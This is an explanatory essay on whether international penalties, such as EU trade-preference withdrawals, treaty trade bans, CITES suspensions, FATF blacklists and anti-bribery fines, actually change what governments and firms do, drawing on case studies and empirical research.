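The EU charges poor countries lower tariffs and can withdraw this preference for serious violations of human rights. Cambodia could export everything except arms to the EU tariff-free. In November 2017 its supreme court dissolved the main opposition party, and the ruling party then won every seat in the 2018 election. The EU began a formal procedure to withdraw the preference in February 2019 and withdrew part of it in August 2020. The withdrawal covered about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth roughly €1 billion a year, mainly certain clothes and shoes, travel goods and sugar.

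Cambodia could still sell these goods in Europe, but buyers had to pay the normal tariff, which is around 12% for most clothing. If sales had stayed the same, that would have come to about €120 million a year, well under 1% of Cambodia's GDP. The government made some concessions while the tariffs were only a threat, such as easing the house arrest of the opposition leader Kem Sokha, but it didn't restore his party. In 2023 a court sentenced him to 27 years for treason, and the authorities kept the largest remaining opposition party out of the election, in which the ruling party won 120 of the 125 seats.

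Sri Lanka had applied for its trade preference, which the EU gives to countries that promise to carry out a list of international conventions. The EU found that Sri Lanka was breaking three of them, on civil rights, torture and children's rights, around the end of its civil war in 2009. In 2010 the EU offered to extend the preference if the government promised in writing to take certain steps. President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government rejected this as interference in its affairs, and the preference ended that August. It had covered exports of about €1.2 billion a year, mostly clothing. The tariff on clothing rose from zero to 9.6%, so the direct cost was again roughly €100 million a year. Clothing exports kept growing.

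Rajapaksa unexpectedly lost the January 2015 election. His successor's government limited the president's powers, ratified a convention against enforced disappearances and asked for the preference back. The EU restored it in May 2017, although Sri Lanka had not yet replaced an anti-terrorism law that allowed long detention without trial. After Rajapaksa's brother became president in 2019, parliament restored many of the powers that the earlier reform had taken from the president, but the EU did not withdraw the preference again.

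As in Hungary, the policy changed when the government did, but the penalty is much less likely to have contributed to the election result in Sri Lanka. Few voters there would have noticed a loss of this size, and the election was mostly about the president's power and his family's role in government. The preference gave the new government a reason to ratify conventions and report on its progress, but it was too small to prevent a later government from reversing the most important reform.

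### Rewards and threatened losses

The prospect of EU membership has improved compliance more than the withdrawal of trade preferences has, but the comparison is unfair because the incentives and the governments differed. Membership brings money, voting rights and access to a huge market, while the two withdrawals cost a small fraction of GDP. Governments that apply to the EU already want what it offers, and their voters usually do too. Cambodia received its preference because it was poor, and its government did not have to promise democratic reform.

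In the formulas, the risk of missing a reward of 10 gives a government the same reason to comply as the risk of losing 10, if the chances and timing are the same. The evidence here can't show that governments respond more strongly to one than to the other. Hungary's frozen funds could count as either a missed reward or a loss, since the EU had set the money aside for Hungary but had not yet paid it.

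Rewards do have a practical advantage, because withholding one takes less agreement than imposing a punishment. A single member's objection can keep a country out of the EU. Once the country has joined, punishing it requires the support of a majority of governments, or nearly all of them. Many governments would rather avoid that quarrel, and some will want the offender's vote on another matter. But the single-member veto also weakens the promise of membership, because one member can keep out an applicant that has complied, as happened to Macedonia.

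An organisation can keep some of its leverage after admitting a state by releasing benefits in instalments, each conditional on evidence that the state is complying. The EU's recovery fund works roughly this way, although Hungary under Orbán still did not meet its conditions.

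## Do treaties that restrict trade with outsiders and violators work better?

Few treaties can offer a government anything as valuable as EU membership, and some use trade restrictions as a penalty instead. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and CITES suspends trade with members that break its rules. Governments have often done what these treaties require, but most of it was fairly easy. The same penalties may be far too small to make governments meet harder demands.

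### The evidence from 53 treaties

In the widest survey of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched some 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, covering 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Trade and finance treaties generally had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no clear effect on average.

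The researchers also looked at four treaty features: a complaints procedure, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. That seems to favour the enforcement school over the managerial school, which relies on transparency and help.

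But the result rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the researchers were comparing two environmental treaties that had enforcement with 31 treaties that did not. Anything else unusual about those two could have produced the same result.

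Enforcement in this study also covers more than exclusion from trade. It includes any specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade penalties are most common in trade and finance treaties, which Poirier says worked with or without enforcement. One possible reason is that a trade partner can respond to a broken promise by withdrawing its own concessions, even if the treaty has no formal procedure.

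It is also hard to tell how much enforcement helped, because the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which normally divides an estimate by its standard error. A small effect in a large sample can therefore have as high a Z-statistic as a large effect in a small sample.

Governments may also accept enforcement mainly where they expect to comply anyway. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, argue that the United States favours penalties that will change other countries' behaviour much more than its own. Since major countries can usually block a treaty's enforcement rules, the treaties that have penalties are not a random sample.

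### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronic parts. From 1990 members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. An outsider could escape the ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended more on what a country did than on whether it had joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

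The economist Scott Barrett has made the best-known argument that the trade ban was responsible. Hovi and Skodvin summarise his three conditions for an effective treaty: the major countries must all take part, make commitments deep enough to matter, and keep them. The trade ban mostly helps with the first. Without it, a country outside the treaty would benefit from other countries' cuts and could also take over their CFC business.

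In Barrett's argument, the penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs each of them 20, after subtracting the benefit to itself. Trade in the controlled goods is worth 1 between any two countries, and the treaty stops it between members and outsiders. If *n* of the other 100 countries have joined, an outsider loses *n* in trade. A country that joins loses its trade with the remaining 100 − *n* and also pays the 20. It does better by joining when

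n > (100 − n) + 20

or, more simply, when *n* is above 60.

| Others that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 + 20 = 100 | Stay out |
| 60 | 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 | No difference |
| 80 | 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 | Join |

Below the tipping point of 60 members, countries do better to leave, and the treaty collapses. Above it, each new member gives outsiders more reason to join, until all have joined. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the difficulty of reaching the tipping point by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controls, had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore didn't risk losing trade as one of a handful of members.

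Members also had a selfish reason to carry out the threat. If CFC factories had moved to countries outside the treaty, the members' cuts would have achieved less, and the trade ban helped prevent that. This self-interest raises *a* in the compliance condition, which is the chance that a country that defies the treaty is excluded. Members seldom had to use the ban because nearly every country joined, so its main success would not appear in a collection of imposed sanctions.

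### Was it the ban or something else?

Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs sooner and more cheaply than many people had expected. DuPont, a large American producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies with substitutes to sell could gain from a worldwide ban. Rich countries also had good reason to cut CFCs to protect their own citizens' health. The United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

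Poorer countries had less reason to act, and the treaty gave them extra time. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to pay for these countries' cuts. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such payments. The trade restrictions were starting to take effect in the same years, so the dates don't show whether the payments or the restrictions mattered more to the two countries.

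Taiwan is a better test of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions because it wasn't eligible for money from the treaty's fund. It couldn't join the treaty, since most countries don't recognise it as a state, but it still phased out CFCs largely on the treaty's schedule. Its large export industries had a lot to lose from the restrictions, though one case can't rule out other motives, such as falling prices for substitutes.

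The ban still matters when substitutes are cheap, because the two work together in Barrett's argument. In the example, if cutting CFCs had cost 60 instead of 20, the tipping point would have been 80. At any cost above 100, there would have been no tipping point, because a country would have stayed out even if all the others had joined. The substitutes and payments lowered the cost of joining enough for a ban on a narrow range of goods to outweigh it. The ban probably did most to bring in the reluctant countries, while the substitutes made it possible to move from cutting CFCs to ending their production.

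The ban was less useful against members that broke the rules. Victor reports that some governments blocked stronger powers for the treaty's procedure for handling breaches because they feared it would be used against them. The procedure's small rewards and penalties were enough only for minor violations, so the pressure on Russia had to come from outside it.

### A climate club

Carbon dioxide is a much harder problem than CFCs because almost every industry emits it. Nordhaus (*Climate Clubs*, 2015) asked whether a broader trade penalty could persuade countries to cut emissions. Members of his club would put a minimum price on their own carbon emissions, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders, regardless of how much carbon went into making them.

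Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining serves its economic interest. He used a computer search to look for a group of members that no region or set of regions would gain by changing. He ran the model for all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from zero to 10%.

His worked example is the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and all the other rich countries already in the club. Without a tariff on outsiders, the United States gains $7 billion a year by staying out, because it benefits from other countries' cuts and spends almost nothing on its own. It would lose $1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion outside the club and gains $35.5 billion inside, so joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off.

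The tariff therefore makes joining worth $52.3 billion more to the United States. Of this, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the other members' tariffs, and the remaining $36.7 billion, about 70%, comes from charging tariffs on countries still outside. So the model's club works partly through the threat of excluding the United States and partly by letting it profit from excluding others, and the second incentive shrinks as more countries join.

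The model's results for participation depend on both the tariff and the carbon price:

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff on participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation from about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Six of 15 regions stay out at 1%; full participation from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | About three members at 2%; only two outsiders at 6% |
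| $100 | 72% | About four members at 9%; some regions stay out even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joins at any of these prices. At a price of $50, a tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible economic gain. In a separate test, Nordhaus started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and gave them no way to penalise outsiders. The group broke up in every run.

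The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the price. Both the price and the cut are four times as large as at $25, so the total cost is about 16 times as high. If the United States' $8.2 billion advantage from staying out grows by the same factor, it reaches roughly $130 billion. A 4% tariff still makes joining only about $52 billion more attractive. At medium tariffs, so few countries join the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide is lower than under the $50 club.

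Bourany (2024) later studied the best design for such a club in a similar setting and also found that members have to lower the carbon tax to get more countries to join. Raising the tariff instead is not easy. Nordhaus chose 10% as his upper limit because he thought higher rates would put a serious burden on trade and enforcement.

### Retaliation

All these results rest on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to accept the change. If retaliation cancelled the $36.7 billion that the United States gains from its own tariffs, its advantage from joining would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. A further loss of more than $7.4 billion would leave it better off outside the club.

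The gain from tariffs is doubtful even without retaliation, because it depends on foreign exporters cutting their prices enough to bear much of the cost. Studies of the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018 and 2019 mostly found that American buyers paid them. Nordhaus reports that varying his assumption about the best tariff rate by a factor of six barely changed the outcomes, but in every version he tested, members could still gain from a small tariff.

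He presents the model as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. The model supports fairly well the narrower claim that countries following their own economic interest will not sign up for expensive emissions cuts without some penalty for staying outside.

### The EU's carbon border charge

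The EU's carbon border charge is the closest thing in practice to Nordhaus's club, but it differs in the most important feature, because it applies only to the carbon emitted in making certain imports, mainly steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe the charge on goods arriving from January 2026, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Its main purpose is to stop factories from moving abroad to avoid the EU's own carbon price.

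Nordhaus argues that charges of this kind do little to bring other countries into a climate agreement, because most emissions come from producing things that are not traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

The incentive can be small. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which 2 million come from making goods for the EU. At a full charge of €75 a tonne, the EU would collect €150 million. If the country taxed those 2 million tonnes itself at the same rate, its exporters would be no worse off and its own treasury would get the money. The government therefore has a good reason to tax the emissions from those exports, but not the other 98 million tonnes.

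Some countries have nevertheless moved towards wider carbon pricing. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. The EU's carbon charge probably influenced the law. China extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. But it had planned to include heavy industry before the EU adopted the charge, so less of that expansion can be attributed to the EU.

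Other governments tried to escape or overturn the charge. Russia brought a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and India objected to the charge in its trade talks with the EU. In a trade deal in August 2025, the United States obtained a promise of more flexibility in how the EU applies the charge. That concession had more to do with bargaining power than with climate policy. Britain agreed to work on linking its carbon market with the EU's, which would exempt British goods and so reward Britain for a carbon price it already had.

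These are mostly responses to an expected cost. The EU's carbon border charge starts small, because EU producers still receive most of their emission permits free, and it reaches its full level only in 2034. Importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 goods until February 2027. A better test will be whether countries such as Turkey charge their own industries a substantial carbon price, and whether the EU keeps the border charge when more powerful trading partners object.

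### Suspending members under CITES

CITES uses trade suspensions mainly against its own members. Its governing committee can recommend that the other members suspend trade with a country, and those members have to carry out the suspension themselves. Some suspensions cover a single species, and others cover all commercial trade in listed species.

Governments have often responded quickly, especially when CITES asked for a document:

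| Country | Suspended | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1991 | A stronger wildlife law | Lifted after about a year |
| Guinea | 2013 | An end to fraudulent export permits | Still suspended in 2020 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2015 | A plan against ivory smuggling | Plan filed within three weeks |
| Laos | 2015 | A plan against ivory smuggling | Plan filed after about six months |
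| Mexico | 2023 | A better plan against illegal fishing | Lifted in under three weeks |

These cases were selected, so they can't show what share of suspended countries return to compliance. They suggest that how long a country takes to comply depends on what it is asked to do. Mexico had to submit a better plan to protect a fish called the totoaba. Writing a plan was fairly easy, and Mexico had a varied legal wildlife trade to lose. Guinea had to stop officials from issuing false permits, including permits for live apes. This threatened the income of people who profited from the permits, and Guinea had much less legal trade at stake.

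A country that leaves CITES still has to meet much the same demands if it wants to sell listed species to members, because members may trade in those species with an outsider only if it supplies papers comparable to those the treaty requires. The United Arab Emirates, which CITES had suspended in 1985, left in 1988 and rejoined in 1990. By contrast, a military government can escape unwelcome demands by leaving ECOWAS.

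CITES can use trade suspensions to get countries to pass laws and write plans, but governments can still neglect these once trade resumes. Thailand got its suspension lifted after passing a new wildlife law in 1992. Some twenty years later, its shops were selling thousands of ivory items, and CITES had to threaten another suspension.

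## Do blacklists of countries change what their governments do?

Blacklists have led many governments to pass laws and some to enforce them, particularly where a country had flights or exports to lose and few other customers. There is much less evidence that they reduce the underlying problems, such as money laundering. Most blacklists depend on banks, airlines or importers to react, whereas CITES tells governments to stop trading with a country it suspends.

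### How a listing is supposed to work

The best-known lists come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its rules require governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF has fewer than 40 full members, but most other countries have promised to follow its rules through regional partner bodies.

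A listing begins with an audit. About five experts study a country's laws and then spend roughly two weeks there, checking whether the police, courts and banks apply them. According to Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks later. If they find serious weaknesses, they can put the country on the "grey list", and the country agrees to a plan with deadlines for fixing them. A country that doesn't cooperate can end up on the blacklist. In the worst cases FATF asks governments to take countermeasures, such as restricting business with the country's banks.

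Grey-listing has no such legal force. American banks don't have to make extra checks on every customer connected with a grey-listed country (National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026)). But the US Treasury tells banks to consider FATF's view of a country when they review their policies (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)), and banks fear fines for handling dirty money. Many use software that sorts countries by risk, and Lagarda and Verastegui say banks typically update it only when FATF publishes a new list. A payment that used to go through automatically may then have to wait for an employee to check it. A foreign bank with little business in the country may find it cheaper to close the accounts.

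When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists a country, local banks and exporters pay more to move money, which gives them a reason to press their government to carry out FATF's action plan. Once the government has done so, FATF sends inspectors to confirm the changes and then takes the country off the list.

On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no one. Côte d'Ivoire had been on the list for two years (The Rio Times' *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (2026)), Monaco since June 2024 (NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026)), Bulgaria for three years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four. The blacklist still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, with countermeasures against Iran and North Korea only.

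### Did listing bring new laws?

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the main case that blacklisting changed what governments did. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she studied how soon countries made financing terrorism a crime, and found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws. She argues that banks moved money away from listed countries, which made it costly not to have the law. In later work, she describes industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines that pushed for reform because they feared a listing.

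The finding about laws is plausible, partly because FATF asks for these laws. But it doesn't show that countries passed them because they lost money. FATF picks countries whose laws are deficient, so listed countries have more left to change than other countries. They also get a written plan, deadlines and repeated contact with experts, which the managerial school would expect to help even if no bank reacted.

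In a separate test of how banks reacted, Morse used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015 and found that what banks owed across borders was about 15% lower when a country was on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned this result in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021) and reran her analysis in a fuller version published later. Her analysis had included only ten listed countries because of gaps in the data on inflation, debt and other control variables. When they dropped those controls, which had made little difference to the estimate, they could include all 47 listed countries, and the fall shrank to about 3%. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, so a modest loss is still possible. They also found no clear fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio investment from abroad or World Bank aid.

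### How much money does a listed country lose?

The most quoted estimate is that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time FATF grey-listed a country. It comes from a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which compared 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. The 2,842 possible control variables were too many to use at once, so Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method called lasso to select those that best predicted either capital flows or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with these variables held constant.

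Kida and Paetzold's 7.6% is a share of quarterly GDP, and it measures a fall in foreign investment and lending, not in income. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, the estimate means that about $1.9 billion less came in per quarter. It covers three quarters before the listing was announced and three after, so other troubles in the same period could account for some of the fall. With only one quarter on either side, the estimate drops to 4.8%.

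Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods at the Inter-American Development Bank, with more listed countries, and got a much smaller effect:

| Study | Listed countries | What fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | Cross-border bank liabilities | About 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 | Cross-border bank liabilities | About 3%, possibly zero |
| Kida and Paetzold | 28 | Capital inflows | 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
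| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 | Bank and capital inflows | 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

They also looked for a sudden break in the quarter when FATF published each listing, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the announcement itself matters, because a country's slower economic problems would not usually get worse in that particular quarter. Other bad news could still have come in the same quarter, though. The studies suggest that the average listed country loses some foreign money, but probably much less than the IMF paper's figure.

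After a country leaves the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returns, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed. A government that meets FATF's demands before it is listed avoids the whole loss, while one that waits may recover only about half of it. Most governments are therefore likely to give in while listing is still only a threat.

Case-Ruchala and Nance argue instead that governments comply because they believe a listing will hurt them. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". But FATF's verdict on a whole country adds little to what banks know, because they must check customers against dozens of lists that often conflict, and they buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist companies. The compliance condition depends on the loss a government expects, so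 FATF could get results with a small penalty as long as officials thought it was large. FATF's influence would weaken if enough governments were listed and noticed little damage.

### Laws on paper

A more serious objection is that governments pass the laws FATF wants and then don't enforce them. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this with an experiment on shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money. International rules require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who the client is. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less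 likely to.

Surprisingly, firms in small tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. FATF had put several tax havens, including the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, on its first blacklist in 2000, but has never listed the United States or Britain. The experiment shows that many countries don't enforce the rules, but it also suggests that pressure may have changed practice in some of the places that faced the most of it. However, tax havens also had their own reasons to supervise these firms, since company formation is a large part of their economies. There was also no similar experiment before 2000 to compare with.

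FATF now rates both a country's laws and how well its system works in practice. In October 2026 FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Many of these countries lack investigators and trained bank supervisors, which a penalty doesn't provide. FATF has agreed to introduce assessments tailored to such countries, so they can start with the most important reforms.

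Pakistan prosecuted militants as well as passing laws. FATF grey-listed it in 2018 and demanded both. In 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 attack on Mumbai, of financing terrorism. In 2022 another court convicted Sajid Mir, who Pakistani officials had earlier said was dead. FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October. The listing probably changed what the state was willing to do, because jailing these men was politically harder than passing a law and Pakistan had long avoided it. The convictions don't show that militant groups received less money.

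No study in the table above measures whether listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results don't show that it does. Laundered money is hidden, and some of it may move to informal transfer networks or digital currencies when banks become stricter.

Governments can also use FATF's rules against their critics. Just Security, an online law journal, describes a study of "grey-list-induced panic" in eight African countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, and warns that governments are using the rules to suppress civil society. A broad law on charity funding may help a country get off the grey list and also make it easier for its government to shut down a human rights group.

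### Powerful countries and the lists

FATF blacklisted Russia from 2000 to 2002, before Russia became a member. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has asked FATF to blacklist Russia again, but Russia is not on the current list.

One reason FATF has not listed Russia is technical, since Russia did fairly well in its last full review, in 2019. Another is political, since FATF decides by consensus and its members include China and India, which have kept up their trade with Russia. The European Commission, which doesn't need their agreement, decided in December 2025 to put Russia on the EU's own list of high-risk countries. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) challenges the common assumption that FATF's listing process is infallible, and points to its politics and biases. If a powerful country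 defies FATF, its chance of being listed (*a* in the compliance condition) may be low whatever its banks do.

### Airlines and fishing fleets

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes serious concerns, but it can't ban anyone, so penalties are left to individual countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, makes its own assessments. If it downgrades a country, that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses ICAO and FATF as models for its proposal to certify countries' rules on AI.

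Thailand faced pressure from both Asian governments and the United States. After an ICAO audit in early 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator, re-examined its airlines and in 2017 grounded the international flights of about a dozen that had not yet passed. ICAO withdrew its warning that October. The FAA had also downgraded Thailand in December 2015, and didn't restore its rating until April 2025. No Thai airline was flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded the country, while flights within Asia were essential to the industry. The pandemic and differences between the two assessments may also explain some of the delay.

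Thailand's third test was over fish. Since 2010 the EU has required countries to show that fish sold in Europe was caught legally. It first gives a country a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and can then ban imports of fish caught by that country's vessels. The EU warned Thailand in April 2015. Thailand rewrote its fishing law, put satellite trackers on its larger boats and began inspecting them whenever they left or entered port. The EU withdrew the warning in January 2019 without imposing a ban.

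These changes affected what happened on the boats, so they are better evidence of compliance than a new law would be. They have also been hard to maintain. Thai fishing companies campaigned against the stricter rules, and in 2024 the lower house of parliament voted to loosen several of them.

The EU warned Cambodia in 2012 and banned fish imports from it in 2014, mainly because Cambodia let foreign-owned ships fly its flag without supervising them. Cambodia later closed its register to foreign ships, but the EU had still not lifted the ban more than ten years after it began. Cambodia sold very little fish to Europe, so the ban gave it little reason to build the inspection system the EU wanted.

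| Country and penalty | Began | Ended | Business at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, ICAO warning | 2015 | 2017 | Flights within Asia |
| Thailand, FAA downgrade | 2015 | 2025 | No existing flights to the United States |
| Mexico, FAA downgrade | 2021 | 2023 | New flights to its largest foreign market |
| Thailand, EU fishing warning | 2015 | 2019 | Large seafood exports |
| Cambodia, EU fishing ban | 2014 | Still in force a decade later | Very little |

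The countries with more business at stake got off the lists sooner. Five cases are too few to prove that this was the reason, and Thailand and Mexico also had more officials and money than Cambodia to make the changes. Compliance can also lapse after a country gets off a list. The FAA had downgraded Mexico once before, in 2010, and restored its rating within four months.

Some countries avoid pressure here as well because they are powerful. The EU has warned South Korea and Taiwan, which both reformed, but it has never warned China, which has the world's largest long-distance fishing fleet and could retaliate against European exports.

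### Why some listings work

In the successful aviation and fishing cases, inspectors asked for specific changes, such as more trained staff or trackers on boats. These changes cost money and annoyed some companies, but they didn't threaten the government's hold on power. Officials also knew who would decide whether to lift the penalty and what the inspectors would check, so they could believe that complying would end it. An airline shut out of Japan or a cannery shut out of Europe would have struggled to find equally good customers elsewhere.

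Iran knows what it must do to get off FATF's blacklist but has not done it. FATF is still asking Iran to make terrorist financing a crime, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). For most governments that is a routine reform, but Iran funds armed groups abroad that other countries regard as terrorists. American sanctions also keep most foreign banks away from Iran whether or not FATF lists it, so it would gain little from complying.

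Myanmar could face countermeasures if it doesn't make further progress by February 2027. FATF is particularly concerned about the compounds where criminal gangs run online scams. Armed groups allied with the army have profited from these compounds, so closing them would hurt the military more than a new banking law would.

Vietnam, which FATF grey-listed in 2023, has the same February deadline, and FATF says it will consider further steps if it sees no tangible improvement. Vietnam depends heavily on exports and on foreign banks to finance them. If it makes the changes by then, after years of slow progress on the grey list, that will be fairly good evidence that the threat of further steps can move a government when grey-listing alone did not.

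## Do firms pay the penalty and carry on?

Governments carry out many international commitments by passing national laws and fining companies that break them. These commitments achieve little if companies pay the fine and carry on, which large companies can often afford to do. Fines have changed companies' conduct mainly where the companies thought they were likely to be caught, or where they faced something worse than the fine.

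### When a breach pays

A firm that cares only about profit gains from breaking a rule when

V > c × (F + M)

V is the profit from the breach and c is the chance that the authorities detect and punish it. F is the fine, including legal costs, and M is the profit the firm loses because customers, lenders or governments stop dealing with it.

Suppose a bribe would win a construction company a contract worth €30 million in profit. If the authorities find out, the company will pay a €200 million fine and lose another €50 million in business. That total loss of €250 million is more than eight times the profit. But if the authorities detect only one such bribe in 20, the expected loss is 0.05 × €250 million, or €12.5 million, and the bribe still pays. To make it unprofitable, the government would have to raise the chance of detection above 12% or the fine above €550 million.

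A firm absorbs a penalty when it incurs the cost but doesn't change the conduct that was penalised. It may accept a lower profit at its shareholders' expense, or raise prices so that customers pay. It may also pass the cost on to suppliers and workers, for example by making suppliers pay for new inspections or by cutting wages.

A single fine for past conduct mostly reduces profit. It doesn't raise the cost of the next sale, and a firm that could have made more by charging more would already have done so. Costs that recur with every sale are easier to pass on. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% and Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown in Britain. Although this was a tax, a firm with as much market power could treat a regular penalty the same way. Passing on the cost also weakens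 the incentive to change, because the owners have less reason to complain to the managers.

### Why companies pay bribes

In 1977, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) examines all 143 cases that American authorities brought against listed companies under this law up to May 2013. On average, the bribes won business worth 3.3% of the company's market value. The officials received 17.8% of that gain, or about 0.6% of the company's value. Companies that were caught lost 5.1% of their value, but the paper estimates that the authorities caught only 6.4% of those that bribed, so the expected penalty was about 0.3%. After subtracting the bribe and the expected penalty, the average company gained about 2.4% of its value.

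To remove that profit, the penalties would have to be 8.3 times as heavy, or the chance of being caught would have to rise to 52.8%.

The 6.4% is the least certain of these figures, because nobody can count the companies that bribed and got away with it. Karpoff and colleagues estimated it from how closely other companies resembled the known offenders. The true chance of being caught could be several times higher without making bribery unprofitable. But their conclusion depends on treating 6.4% as the overall chance, as they do in the paper. In a summary of the paper, they call it the chance in any given year, which would add up to about 48% for a scheme lasting ten years.

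Lost business, M in the formula, was close to zero for most of these companies. Those charged only with bribery lost 2.6% of their share value when the news came out, with no significant damage to their dealings with customers, suppliers or investors. Even after paying the penalty, they were on average slightly better off than if they had never bribed. The 13 companies also charged with financial fraud lost 33.1%, apparently because investors cared far more about false accounts than about bribes to foreign officials.

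### Did the anti-bribery treaty change conduct?

American companies complained that the 1977 law put them at a disadvantage, and the United States pressed other countries to adopt similar laws. This led to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The convention's 46 members must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials, but there is no trade penalty for members that don't. Members review each other's records and publish their criticisms, and from 2010 these reviews focused on whether governments were bringing cases. Members brought 259 cases between 2005 and 2009 and 641 in the next five years.

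Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether this made foreign companies in Vietnam pay fewer bribes. Companies won't usually admit to bribery, so the researchers gave half of them a list of three harmless ways to speed up registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and gave the other half the same list with a bribe added. Each company reported only how many items it had used, so nobody could tell which ones had paid a bribe. The average was 1.629 for the first list and 1.882 for the second, which implies that about 25% of companies had paid one.

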